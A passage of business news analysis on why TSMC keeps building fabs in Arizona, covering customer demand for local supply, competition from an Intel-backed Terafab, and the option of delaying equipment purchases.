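American customers also want local production, partly because a war or blockade could cut off supplies from Taiwan, so a customer can press TSMC for a fab in Arizona without wanting more chips in total. Many of those customers also aren't buying chips for AI data centres. Apple's Tim Cook said at the ceremony that the Arizona site would have made more than 100 million Apple chips by the end of the year, Deutscher reported.

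Competition gives TSMC another reason to build. Intel joined Terafab in April and should contribute expertise in design, manufacturing and packaging. If TSMC stayed out, Musk's companies might help Intel become a serious alternative. In October Wei said TSMC did not intend to leave business to others and wanted every opportunity it could get.

TSMC's American projects are also easier to slow down than they look. Most of the cost of a modern fab is in its machines, so TSMC can put up the building and wait to order the machines until it is surer of its customers' demand. The machines going into the second Arizona fab are therefore much better evidence of what TSMC expects than the ground-breaking for the fifth.
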